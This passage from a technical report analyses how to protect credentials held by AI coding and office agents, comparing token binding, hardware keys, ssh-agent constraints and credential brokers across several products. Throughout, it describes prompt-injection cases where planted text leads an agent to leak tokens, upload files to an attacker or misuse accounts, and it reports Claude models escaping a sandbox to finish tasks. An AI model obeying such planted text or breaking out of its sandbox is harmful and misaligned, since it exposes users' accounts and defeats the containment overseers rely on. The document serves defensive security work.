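But the person who touches the key may not know what they are approving. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to upload a bug fix, and planted text leads it to log in to a production server first. The security key blinks, and the user touches it, thinking the upload has started. The production server receives a valid signature and a flag that correctly records the touch. A careful user might get suspicious when the key blinks again for the upload, but most security keys have no screen to show what either request was for. For this reason, Miller considers a touch only a little better than a pop-up.

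W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, distinguishes user presence, user verification and user consent. A test of user presence gives a yes-or-no answer, typically from a touch. User verification adds a PIN or a fingerprint to confirm it is the same user as before. User consent means the person agrees to what is being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. In the example, a fingerprint reader would confirm that the right person touched the key, but that person would still not have consented to the production login.

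On the web, the signature also covers the site's address, so a fake site can't pass on a signature that the real site will accept. The security key relies on the browser to supply the correct address. Including the address protects people from phishing, but it does little to stop an AI agent from misusing an account on the genuine site, because the address is correct.

How long an approval lasts also matters. Android developers can require the user to authenticate for each signature or allow all signatures for a period after the user unlocks the device. During that period, an agent that controls the app can get signatures for the attacker's requests. Requiring approval for each signature is safer, provided the approval prompt describes the action and the agent can't change the description.

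### Limiting a key to certain servers

OpenSSH 8.9, released in 2022, added a protection that doesn't require anyone to be present. When users add a key to ssh-agent, they can restrict it to the servers and accounts they list. Miller calls these restrictions destination constraints.

For this to work, ssh-agent needs reliable information about the server. When a connection opens, the server signs the connection's identifier with its own key. The SSH program passes this signature to ssh-agent, which checks it and compares the server's key with the list. If the server isn't on the list, ssh-agent refuses to sign the login request. An attacker can't get around this by giving a false name for the server, because ssh-agent also requires a valid signature from that server's key.

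Suppose a developer limits a key to a code host and a test server. If planted text leads an AI agent to try the production server, ssh-agent won't sign the login. But it will still sign a login to the code host, even if planted text has led the agent to overwrite a project there. The constraint only limits where the key can log in, so the code host has to limit what the account can do afterwards.

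According to OpenBSD's manual, keys have no destination constraints by default. To set them, the user must have each server's key on file. With agent forwarding, the software on the remote computers must also support these constraints. An attacker who controls one of those computers can still use the key for any login the user permitted through it.

The constraints work only for logins. Developers also use SSH keys to sign code changes, but those signatures don't name a server that ssh-agent can check against the list, so it won't make them with a constrained key. Only ssh-agent enforces the constraints, so a program can bypass them if it can read the same key from a file without a passphrase.

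### Speed and unattended work

TPMs are slow, which limits how often a client can prove that it has the key. Rubery notes that all the programs on a computer share the TPM, and that even DBSC's occasional renewals may exceed the TPM's rate limits if there are too many of them.

Other hardware can sign more often. Microsoft's *Securing Sensitive Mobile Operations with Device-Bound Request Signing* (2025) describes phone apps that sign every request with a key in the phone's secure hardware. Signing and checking each request adds milliseconds, and frequent signing can drain the battery, especially on older phones.

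On Windows, developers can also keep keys in an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the system. According to Microsoft's *Advancing key protection in Windows using VBS* (2024), this is faster than dedicated hardware, and even an attacker with administrator rights can't export the keys. A TPM key encrypts them when not in use. Microsoft still recommends dedicated hardware where it is fast enough. Either method could suit an AI agent that signs many API requests with DPoP, but neither would restrict which requests the agent makes.

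Requiring a touch for every signature is impractical for most agents. An agent that makes 600 API requests in an hour would need a touch every six seconds, and people who approve that many prompts soon stop reading them. An agent working overnight would have to stop at its first request and wait for someone to approve it.

Keeping keys in hardware also causes a problem for automated cloud jobs that run on a new temporary computer each time. Because the key can't leave the hardware, the job can't reuse its old key on the new computer. It has to create a new one and get the service to accept it, which requires some other credential or proof of identity. People who lose a security key face a similar problem unless they have already registered a second one.

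A developer can use two keys to avoid most of these interruptions. The agent does routine work, such as reading a repository, with a hardware key that needs no touch. The service accepts only a touch-protected key for a few serious actions, such as publishing a release. The service has to enforce this restriction, since otherwise the agent could publish with the routine key.

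## Which protections hold when the agent runs inside the session

Secure hardware can stop an attacker from copying a key, but an attacker who controls an agent may not need a copy. The agent runs as the user, on the user's own device, while the user's session is live. A protection still works in this setting if it makes a harmful request fail even when the agent follows all of the attacker's instructions.

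Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) propose a similar standard in *Delegation Without Trust*. They call a system well governed only if an agent whose output an attacker fully controls still can't exceed the authority that people explicitly delegated to it. Assuming full attacker control is pessimistic, because recent models resist most injected instructions. But the assumption suits a comparison of credentials, since a protection that depends on the model behaving well doesn't help once the model misbehaves.

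Which protections hold also depends on how much the attacker controls. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agent credentials, distinguishes an attacker who can only plant text from one whose code runs on the agent's computer under the same user account. Planted text can steer the agent's tool calls, while malicious code can also contact the key store directly. If the agent has a shell, the first attacker can gain the second's access by planting text that leads the agent to install a package containing malicious code.

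### What the DPoP and DBSC standards exclude

Fett and colleagues, who designed DPoP, warn that its security "is no longer guaranteed" once an attacker can run any code in the client's context. They also exclude attacks by scripts in web pages from the standard's scope. Even if the key cannot be exported, the attacker can get new proofs from the client while it is online, and can use them on the victim's device or send them with the token to another computer.

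Fett and colleagues also describe an attacker who uses the client to obtain new tokens bound to the attacker's own key. Those tokens work on the attacker's computer even when the client is offline.

DBSC also doesn't try to stop attackers while they are still on the device. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* notes that they can keep collecting fresh cookies. DBSC is meant to keep temporary access from becoming long-term access. Once the malware is gone, the attacker should lose the session within one renewal period.

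Temporary access can still become permanent when people log in to one site through another, such as a company's sign-in page. According to the W3C draft, most sign-in services don't ask for a password if the user is already logged in. Malware can therefore complete a login by itself and register a new session with a key it can copy. Under the draft's solution, the site accepts only the key that the sign-in service already associates with the user's session. This works if the user logged in to the sign-in service before the malware arrived. Ackerman and colleagues described this part of DBSC as still under development in April 2026.

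*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition of the confused deputy that helps explain these exclusions. There is a confused deputy when, for some requester *U*, deputy *D* and privilege *p*:

1. *U* does not have *p*.
2. *D* has *p*.
3. *U* sends a request to *D*.
4. *D* exercises *p* as a consequence of that request.

In the earlier example, *U* is the person who wrote the bug report, *D* is the agent, and *p* is the right to make the private repository public. Proof of possession helps the service confirm that *D* has *p*. It doesn't show whose request led *D* to use *p*, so the service can't detect the fourth condition.

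### How standards writers classify attacks on browser applications

Web developers have dealt for years with a similar problem, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run inside someone else's web page with the same privileges as the page's own code. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, 2026) describes what such a script can do to an application that uses OAuth tokens. It was a draft until August 2026. It is now RFC 10017, a Best Current Practice, according to the RFC Editor's *BCP 212, RFC 10017 on OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (2026).

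The document treats stealing tokens, obtaining new tokens and sending requests through the user's own client as separate attacks, because they need different defences. One defence is to keep the tokens on the application's server. The browser receives only a cookie, and the server adds the right token to each request before forwarding it. The server also obtains tokens with its own credentials, which a script in the browser can't use.

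| Attack | Do short token lifetimes help? | Does DPoP with a non-exportable key help? | Does keeping the tokens on a server help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the current tokens once | Yes, the tokens soon expire | Yes, the thief also needs proofs from the user's browser | Yes, the browser has no tokens to steal |
| Stealing each new token as it arrives | No, the thief always has the latest one | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason |
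| Obtaining new tokens through a login in the background | No, the new tokens are independent of the old ones | No, the attacker binds them to a different key | Yes, the script lacks the server's credentials |
| Sending requests through the user's own client | No | No | No |

Parecki and colleagues report wide agreement that an application's own security measures can't prevent the attack in the last row. A separate component that adds the token to the application's requests will also add it to the attacker's. This also applies to an AI agent whose credentials are in a separate process.

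They still consider control of the client less serious than a stolen token. A thief with a bearer token can send any request to any service that accepts it, whereas a script has to work within the client's restrictions. For example, a company's admin server can refuse requests from pages on its public website, even if they carry a token it would otherwise accept.

### How an injected agent differs from an injected script

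An injected agent's requests are comparable to an injected script's, because both use the legitimate client with its real token and key.

Keeping planted text away from an agent is harder than keeping malicious scripts out of a web page. Web developers can encode outside text so that the browser displays it instead of running it, and they can list the scripts a page may load. Parecki and colleagues recommend both, though they accept that some attackers will still get through. A language model has no equivalent of encoding, so the DPoP standard's main advice, to keep untrusted code out, is much less useful for agents.

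An agent can usually do more damage as well. Browsers keep scripts from one website largely separate from other websites, while an agent with a shell may have access to the user's files and to tools for several services. In the example, the browser enforces the rule that protects the admin server, but a command-line program doesn't have to follow it. Hijacking a command-line agent may therefore be closer in severity to stealing a token than the ranking for browser applications suggests.

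An agent may also run longer than a script in a page. The script normally stops when the user closes the page, but people leave agents working unsupervised for hours.

In one respect, though, an agent is easier to control than a script running in the page. Planted text affects only the model's output, and the separate software that carries out each tool call can block it. A script runs alongside the page's own security checks and can change them.

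Ganesan's design relies on this separation. A protected process holds a different key for each service. The software that launched the agent determines from the live connection which service the agent is contacting, so the model can't give a false service name. If planted text sends the agent to an attacker's server, the process has no key for that server and can't sign in to it.

The process also refuses to sign for programs that it didn't launch, which should stop most other malicious code on the computer. This check doesn't stop the agent, because the process launched it. Ganesan accepts that planted text can still lead the agent to misuse any service it has permission to use. He has not yet built a full version of the design.

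The separation helps only if the agent can't change the software that checks it. Ganesan cites coding agents where settings files in a repository could bypass the prompt asking whether the user trusts the project.

### Testing ten properties of tokens

The table shows the result of the test for ten properties that a token or the system around it can have, assuming each works as designed.

| Property | Who enforces it | Does it stop someone using a copy elsewhere? | Does it stop misuse in place? |
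|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: unauthorised programs can't read the token | The operating system or the program that stores the token | Yes, by preventing the copy | No, the agent can use a tool that has the token |
| Non-exportability: nobody can copy the private key | The hardware or operating system | Only if the service requires signatures from that key | No, the agent can get signatures |
| Sender constraint: the token works only with proof of possession | The service that receives the token | Yes, unless the attacker also gets proofs from the client | No, the client supplies the proof |
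| Freshness: the proof must be recent | The service | It stops old proofs | No, the client makes new ones |
| Audience: only certain services accept the token | Each service | Only at services outside the audience | Only at services outside the audience |
| Scope: the token permits only certain actions | The service | Only for actions outside the scope | Only for actions outside the scope |
| Lifetime: the token expires | The service | Yes, after expiry | Only if the client can't renew it |
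| Revocability: someone can cancel the token early | The authorization server, and services that check with it | Yes, after revocation | Yes, after revocation, if the client can't get another token |
| User presence: a person must touch a device | The device, and the service that checks for the touch | Yes, if each request needs a touch | Only when the user doesn't touch the device |
| Approval tied to one transaction: a person must approve the exact action | The service, which checks the signed approval | Yes, for any other transaction | Yes, if the user sees the real details and refuses |

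Secrecy, non-exportability, sender constraint and freshness all fail when the agent runs inside the session. They restrict who can use a token or how old a proof can be, and the agent meets these conditions by running on the user's device. Dantuluri and Sundi reach a similar conclusion from the standards. They list eight requirements for a secure agent system and find that DPoP and mutual TLS each meet only one, sender constraint. In their analysis, sender constraint protects against token theft but not against a confused deputy.

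In one experiment, researchers built an authorization broker, a program that checks each tool call, and used sender constraint, which ties every token to the identity of the agent that received it. A stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the agent's identity and failed otherwise. An attacker who controls the agent through planted text doesn't have to steal that identity, because the agent itself presents it.

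#### Audience and scope

A token's audience and scope restrict a request regardless of who sends it, so they limit an injected agent as well as a thief. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Dantuluri and Sundi compared an agent that had a broad bearer token with one whose token covered only its current task. After an attacker took control, the agent with the broad token could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment, while the agent with the restricted token could perform 1.5 on average. This difference largely follows from the simulation's design, because each restricted token permitted only the actions in one small task, and real tasks are harder to define that precisely.

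Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells a similar product, also report that their broker blocked the confused deputy attack. But their standard only requires that the agent stay within its delegated authority. If the task includes a dangerous permission, such as changing who can see a repository, the broker will let the attacker use it.

Rules about combinations of actions can reduce the remaining risk. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a model in which software outside the agent blocks sequences of actions that could leak data, even if each action is allowed on its own. For example, an agent that has read a private file might then be blocked from posting publicly. The proposal doesn't cover harm from a single permitted action or from the details of that action, so an agent allowed to pay suppliers could still pay the wrong one.

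#### Lifetime and revocation

A short token lifetime does little to prevent misuse within the session while the client can renew the token, but it can make revocation more effective. Many APIs check access tokens without contacting the authorization server, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires. If the server also refuses to renew the token, an agent with a ten-minute token loses access within ten minutes, while an agent with a one-day token might keep access for up to a day.

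Someone or something still has to notice the misuse before revoking the token. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that DPoP and CAEP (a standard for telling services about changes that affect a session) determine who holds a token and when it remains valid, but not which actions it should permit.

#### Presence and approval

A touch proves that someone was at the device but not what they meant to approve, as the production login example showed. Approval tied to one transaction is stronger. In Ganesan's design, the user's phone or another device displays a summary of the action and signs a hash of its details. The service checks this signature, so an attacker can't use an approval for one action to carry out another. The agent also can't approve its own request, because the user's device holds the key.

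AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents, also relies on signed limits. Its security document says that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker, according to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026). AP2 therefore tries to limit the damage by checking each purchase against constraints in a signed mandate, such as a list of permitted payees or a range of amounts.

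These constraints help only if the developer sets them. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* found no constraints in the mandates of an AP2 agent for purchases that the user confirms. An agent for purchases made without the user present did include permitted payees and a range of amounts. Without constraints, protection depends heavily on the user noticing something wrong. The signature can show that the user approved a shopping cart, but not whether planted text influenced what the agent put in it.

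### Comparing a copied token with a local request

Suppose a developer logs in to a code host at 9:00 for an eight-hour session. The access token lasts ten minutes, and the client uses a refresh token to replace it. DPoP binds both tokens to a key in the computer's TPM, which signs without requiring a touch. The code host checks a DPoP proof with every request.

At 9:04 an agent reads planted text. In one version of the story, it sends copies of both tokens to a thief. In the other, it stays on the developer's computer and makes the attacker's requests itself:

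| Time | The thief, using copies on another computer | The agent, using the tokens on the developer's computer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:04 | The code host refuses the access token because the thief has no proof | The client signs a proof, and the code host accepts the request |
| 9:10 | The access token expires, and the authorization server refuses the refresh token because the thief can't sign | The access token expires, and the client signs a renewal request and gets a new one |
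| 9:20 to 16:50 | Nothing works | The client renews the token 46 more times, and the attacker's requests still work |
| 17:00 | Nothing works | The session ends, and the developer has to log in again |

Binding the tokens stops the thief from getting any access with the copies, but it doesn't shorten the 7 hours and 56 minutes during which the agent can misuse the account. If both tokens had been bearer tokens, the copied access token would have worked for six minutes, and the copied refresh token could have given the thief access for the rest of the session, or longer if the server had not tied it to the session.

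Changing the token's lifetime doesn't shorten the agent's access either. If a session lasts for *S* and the misuse begins at *t*, the agent can continue for *S* − *t*. A one-minute access token would need many more renewals, but the client would handle them automatically. Limiting the session to two hours would reduce the agent's access to 1 hour and 56 minutes if the misuse began four minutes in. The developer could also end the session as soon as the agent finishes its work.

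The TPM slows the agent only slightly. W3C reports that the median TPM signature took 200 milliseconds in Chrome's studies. Even at one signature at a time, this allows about 18,000 requests an hour.

If the agent sends proofs to the thief along with the tokens, the thief can make requests from another computer for as long as the agent keeps supplying proofs. If the developer stops the agent at 11:00, just after the client has renewed the access token, any proofs the agent made in advance stop working by 11:10, when that token expires. They would stop sooner if the code host required recent nonces.

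In all these cases, the attacker might also use the session to create a longer-lasting credential, such as an API key or a new OAuth token bound to the attacker's own key. Ending the session at 17:00 wouldn't necessarily cancel that credential. To prevent this, the code host could require the user to approve each new credential through a process the agent can't complete. Parecki and colleagues consider requiring approval for every OAuth login impractical, because many websites rely on logging people in without asking again. It may be more practical for developer accounts, where people create credentials less often.

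### Does it help to keep attackers on the device?

Supporters of token binding can reply that it is still useful if it forces attackers to work on the user's device. According to the W3C draft, malware that has to act locally is easier to detect and stop. The attacker should also lose access when the session ends.

This reply is strongest when the attacker wants to collect tokens from many people. Criminals often bundle and sell stolen access, according to Ackerman and colleagues, and a buyer can't do much with a token that needs someone else's TPM. Someone who plants text in a popular project faces the same problem. They could collect copies of bearer tokens and look through each account later, but with bound tokens they have to decide on the harmful requests in advance or keep control of each agent while it runs.

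*AI Identity* also argues that DPoP is especially valuable for agents, because their tokens typically last longer than people's and are more likely to pass through tool servers and other agents. Any of those servers or agents could leak a copy of the token. Binding protects against such leaks even when there is no prompt injection.

It is unclear whether local misuse is easier to detect than token theft. The device's owner may have an advantage, because the agent's software can record its commands and the owner can stop the agent. But the service loses a useful clue, since a stolen token often arrives from an unfamiliar computer or network, while an injected agent uses the user's own. W3C gives no figures on how often local misuse is detected. The reduction Google reported for DBSC was in session theft, so it doesn't answer this question.

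Security software may also have trouble detecting the attack. It can look for known malware, but the user chose to install the AI agent, which normally reads files and calls APIs. A person reviewing the agent's commands would have to know what the user had asked for to recognise an attack.

*HDP* (2026) describes a protocol that records how a person's authority passes from one agent to another. If an injected agent acts without adding an entry, investigators can see that one is missing. But planted text could lead a legitimate agent to add a valid entry that misdescribes what it is doing, and the protocol alone can't detect this. Parecki and colleagues suggest looking for unusual activity on the server that holds an application's tokens, because all the application's requests pass through it. The server could also limit how many requests the application makes, which would slow an attacker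 even if nobody noticed the attack.

Device binding doesn't always keep the attacker's requests on the device, because the agent can keep sending the attacker proofs or fresh cookies until someone stops it. A service might flag the session as suspicious if it alternates between two distant networks.

Binding is worth having for these reasons, but organisations shouldn't count it as protection against the agent itself. Ending a session stops further requests but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agent makes a private repository public for one minute, someone may copy it in that time.

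The injected text may also remain after the attack. The user has to find it, perhaps in a bug report or a project file, rather than remove a malicious program as they would after a malware infection. If the text is still there when the user next logs in, the agent may read it again and misuse the new session.

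## Keeping credentials outside the agent's reach

A credential broker runs outside the agent, holds the real credential, and adds it to requests that its rules allow. The agent can still use the account, but it has no copy of the token to send to an attacker. Unlike DPoP and DBSC, a broker needs no support from the service, so it can protect fixed API keys and other bearer tokens.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a request to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the agent's environment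 could have stopped the leak, by keeping the credential file out of reach or blocking the outgoing request.

### How a request passes through a broker

Suppose a developer wants an agent to work with a code host through the host's command-line tool. With a typical broker, a request goes like this:

1. The developer gives the broker an access token and lists the addresses that may receive it. The agent's sandbox gets a placeholder, a meaningless string in the environment variable where the token would normally be.
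2. The agent runs the command-line tool, which reads the placeholder and puts it in the request header as if it were the token.
3. The request leaves the sandbox through the broker, which decrypts it. The sandbox has to trust a certificate that the broker controls, since otherwise the tool would reject the connection.
4. The broker checks the destination. If the address is on the list, the broker replaces the placeholder with the token. If not, it refuses the request or sends it with the placeholder still in it.
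5. The broker encrypts the request again and forwards it. The code host receives an ordinary request with a valid token.
6. Some brokers search the reply for copies of the token and remove them before passing the reply to the agent.

If planted text leads this agent to post its environment variables in a public comment, the comment will contain only the placeholder. An attacker who copies the placeholder can't use it, because the code host doesn't recognise it and the attacker's requests don't go through the broker.

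A broker that checks only the destination of a request prevents an agent from leaking the token but not from misusing it. If planted text leads the agent to make a private repository public, the broker adds the token as usual because the code host is an allowed destination.

In another version of the design, the agent calls a tool by name, and a process outside the sandbox builds and sends the authenticated request. The agent doesn't even handle a placeholder, and it has less control over the request because it can only fill in the values that the tool accepts.

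### Programs that need more than a placeholder

A placeholder works only if the program sends the secret unchanged. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* gives AWS's Signature Version 4 as an exception, because a client that signs with the placeholder would calculate the wrong signature. Other programs check a key's format when they start and may reject the placeholder.

DPoP causes a similar problem, because a client inside the sandbox would hash the placeholder instead of the access token. To use a DPoP-bound token, the broker would have to hold the private key and make the proofs itself.

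Some programs send a service a stored secret in exchange for a short-lived token, which they use for later requests. Anthropic warns that its broker changes only outgoing requests, so the new token reaches the sandbox in readable form. It advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token with the broker.

If the agent can ask a service to create an API key, the new key will probably reach the agent in the reply. A broker that removes secrets from replies may not prevent this, because it searches only for the secret it inserted.

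### The isolation a broker needs

A broker doesn't protect a credential if the agent can read the broker's files or memory. If both ran under the developer's account on a laptop, the agent's shell might open the broker's credential file. The designs in use therefore run the agent's commands in a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes with its own restricted view of the computer's files and network. A virtual machine also has its own operating system.

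*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes an experimental broker that relies on the operating system to keep processes apart and correctly identify the process that contacts the broker. It also assumes that the attacker lacks administrator rights on the computer, because an administrator could read the broker's memory or replace its program. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists similar assumptions for GitHub's coding agents, which rely on the hardware, the operating system's core, the software that runs the containers, and GitHub's own firewall and gateway.

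Anthropic found that the long-established isolation software in its products held up, while components it wrote itself failed. It also reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that a capable agent will miss a flaw in the isolation around a broker.

An agent can't send out a brokered credential it doesn't have, even with full internet access. Network settings matter more for the other secrets in the sandbox, such as one a developer has left in a project file, which an agent with that access can send out.

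### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access only its own settings folder and the folders the user selects. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine gets a separate session token with fewer permissions, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own login.

Anthropic originally ran Cowork's whole agent inside the virtual machine, but Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the software that directs the agent outside and kept code execution inside. Local MCP servers also run outside, on the user's computer, so the virtual machine doesn't protect the credentials they use. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software the user has installed.

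Someone outside Anthropic later reported a flaw in Cowork that involved an attacker's credential instead of the user's. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work.

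Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that lets a request through to its API only if the request carries the session's own token. The proxy has to be on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. So a broker should also check for credentials that the agent supplies itself. CapSeal, for example, refuses any request where the agent has included its own login header.

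### Managed Agents

Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents in the cloud. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the first version ran Claude's code in the same container as the credentials. An attacker could therefore steal tokens just by planting text that persuaded Claude to read its own environment, and could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

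Anthropic moved credentials into vaults outside the agent's sandbox. When Claude uses an MCP tool, a proxy gets the right credential from the vault and calls the outside service, so neither Claude nor the software that directs it receives the credential. Anthropic had considered giving the agent narrower tokens instead, but thought this would depend on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with them, and that those assumptions become less safe as models improve.

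Anthropic has since extended vaults to command-line tools (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). The sandbox holds a placeholder, which Anthropic replaces with the real key as the request leaves the sandbox. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes the same arrangement for Google's Gemini API, with a dummy GitHub token in the sandbox.

Developers using Anthropic's version choose which hosts may receive the key and whether the key replaces the placeholder in the request's header, its body or both (the default). Anthropic considers it safer to replace the placeholder only in the header, because an agent often builds the body from material it is working on. If the placeholder ends up in that material, the service could receive the real key as ordinary content and show it to other people.

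It is less clear where Managed Agents keeps repository tokens. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then "wires" the token into the local Git settings so the agent can upload changes without handling it. If those settings contain the token itself, a shell command could read it. *Managed Agents*, a developer guide apparently from Anthropic, describes a safer arrangement in which the token never enters the container and a proxy adds it to Git requests after they leave.

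Developers can reduce the risk either way by limiting the token's permissions. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* recommends granting only those the task requires. An agent that only has to read a public repository needs no token. Developers can also replace a token while a session is running.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, when Anthropic hosts a Claude Code session, GitHub credentials never enter the session's virtual machine, and a proxy attaches them to GitHub requests.

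Credentials can still reach the cloud with the code. If Claude Code can't copy the project from GitHub, it may upload the developer's local version instead. On macOS and Linux, but not Windows, the upload leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain credentials. On all three systems, it includes any credentials already committed to the project's history.

#### Default network access

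Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* says that new Managed Agents environments have unrestricted internet access by default when created through the API, but limited access when created in Claude Studio. Unrestricted access still excludes a general list of unsafe sites. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* says that a sandbox with limited access can't reach any outside hosts until the developer allows some. One setting allows a group of package registries and code hosts, including npm and GitHub.

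Pluto Security tested the service in April 2026 and found that limited mode allowed more hosts than the developer had listed. The company permitted one host and found six others on the sandbox's list, mostly for Anthropic's own operations. Anthropic's documentation has changed since then, so the list may have too.

Pluto Security also found a readable credential inside the sandbox, a signed token that the sandbox used to identify itself to Anthropic's network proxy. The proxy rejected the token when the testers tried it from another container, so a stolen copy would have been of little direct use. But the token revealed the customer's organisation identifier and the hosts the sandbox could contact.

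### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents on GitHub Actions, the service involved in both Clinejection and Comment and Control. In an ordinary Actions job, every process can read the secrets in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that Agentic Workflows instead runs the agent in its own container and keeps the credentials it needs in two others. One contains an API proxy that has the key for the language model. The other contains a gateway that starts the MCP servers and is the only component with access to their credentials.

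This would have protected some of what researchers reached in Comment and Control, such as the API key for Google's model. It would also have protected the Anthropic API key in Cline's issue agent. But it wouldn't have protected Cline's publishing tokens, because they belonged to other workflows.

The API proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container is using it, and GitHub warns developers not to rely on it to tell programs apart. If the agent installs a malicious package, it can't copy the key, but it may be able to use the language model at the project owner's expense.

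Files are harder than keys to isolate from a coding agent, because the agent needs compilers and other tools on the computer that runs the job. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of that computer's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. In this mode, according to *Security Architecture*, the agent can also read and write the home directory and the shared folder for temporary files. If an earlier step in the job saves a credential somewhere GitHub hasn't covered, the agent might be able to read it.

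By default, the product runs in a strict mode, where the workflow's author must specify network access and can't use wildcards to allow whole groups of domains. The agent gets read-only permissions, and GitHub holds back the agent's proposed changes until they pass separate checks.

### Docker's sandbox proxy

Docker Sandboxes can run a coding agent on the developer's own computer, with a broker outside the sandbox. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the broker keeps credentials in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux computer without a keychain, it stores them in a file that any program running as the developer may be able to read.

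The broker adds credentials only to encrypted requests. For a service it manages, it overwrites the login header, so the agent can't substitute another key there. It still forwards unencrypted requests and doesn't remove any credential the agent has supplied.

Developers can have the broker fetch their GitHub token from the GitHub command-line tool on their computer. The agent can then open pull requests and issues as it would outside the sandbox. Docker states that the sandbox never stores the token in plain text, but this setup still gives the agent every permission that the developer's usual login has.

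Docker's broker does more than Anthropic's to mask secrets in replies. Docker has an experimental feature called custom secrets for services that don't fit the standard setup. After inserting a custom secret, the broker searches the reply for it and masks it, whether it appears as the original text or in any of three common encodings. Docker says this can't guarantee secrecy, because a service might split the secret across several fields, and the broker doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way connections.

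Some credentials can still get into the sandbox. A kit, Docker's configuration package for an agent, can request that OAuth tokens reach the agent unmasked. Docker also forwards the developer's ssh-agent by default, although kits in the latest format have to request it. Programs in the sandbox can then use the developer's SSH keys to sign data, though they can't copy the keys.

The four products compare as follows:

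| Product | What it keeps outside the sandbox | What the agent may still reach | Default network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | The user's credentials | A limited session token and any secrets in the selected folders | Approved destinations, including Anthropic's API |
| Managed Agents | Credentials in vaults | Tokens that services return, secrets in files, and possibly the repository token | Unrestricted through the API, limited through Claude Studio |
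| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Keys for the language model and MCP servers | Use of the language model, and perhaps credential files in uncovered folders | Only what the workflow's author specifies |
| Docker Sandboxes | Stored API keys and OAuth tokens | SSH signatures, unmasked OAuth tokens if the kit requests them, and secrets in project files | Governed by a separate network policy |

### CapSeal's test of leakage and misuse

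CapSeal is stricter than a broker that checks only the destination. The agent first asks for permission to do a particular kind of task and receives a temporary handle that works only in the current session. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks that it hasn't expired, that the request isn't a replay and that the agent hasn't exceeded its quota. For a web request, it then checks the method, host and path, and whether the body has the permitted structure. The broker adds the API key only after all these checks pass.

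For SSH, CapSeal avoids the signing oracle by running the remote command itself. It allows only approved commands, and it checks the server's key against one on record so that an attacker can't redirect the agent to a different server. Jin and colleagues accept that developers who rely on SSH agent forwarding would have to change how they work.

The CapSeal paper compares the system with two baselines in which the agent had direct access to the credentials. When a scripted prompt asked the agent to reveal an API key used for web requests, the key leaked in every trial with each baseline and in none with CapSeal. This is strong evidence that separating the agent from the key worked as designed, although the comparison was easy because both baselines always leaked. SSH keys didn't leak in any of the three systems, so the test can't show whether CapSeal helps protect them.

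The test also doesn't show whether CapSeal prevents misuse. Jin and colleagues tried to get each system to contact an unauthorised address or run a forbidden command, and every attempt failed, even with the baselines. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of successful attempts on each system is 0% to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials. The scenarios covered only actions outside the agent's permissions, and an attacker who stays within those permissions would be harder to stop.

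The broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request that took 0.160 milliseconds without it, and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command that took 7.470. Jin and colleagues ran the target servers locally and left the language model out of the measurement. A request to a service over the internet commonly takes tens of milliseconds or more, so few users would notice the delay.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

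Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault. They work for Corvic AI, the company that makes it. They also describe how a credential leak develops in five stages:

1. **Introduction:** someone puts a secret where the agent can see it, for example by pasting an API key into a chat.
2. **Propagation:** the system copies the secret into its conversation history, logs, memory or generated code.
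3. **Trigger:** planted text, a malicious tool or an ordinary mistake leads the agent to reveal or misuse the secret.
4. **Execution:** someone uses the secret to read, change or delete data.
5. **Persistence:** the secret keeps working elsewhere after the session has ended.

A broker can prevent the first two stages for the credentials it holds, because those secrets never enter the conversation or the sandbox. Kenney and colleagues don't think a broker is enough for the last two stages. An agent without a copy of the secret can still ask the broker to delete something, and the effects can outlast the session.

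In September 2026, testers ran 16 checks from inside the product's sandbox, and all gave the results they had specified in advance. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded even though the program that made it had no token. The testers found no credentials in the 20 environment variables or in 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the GitHub token. The successful GitHub request shows that the sandbox had network access, so a lack of access does not explain why nothing leaked.

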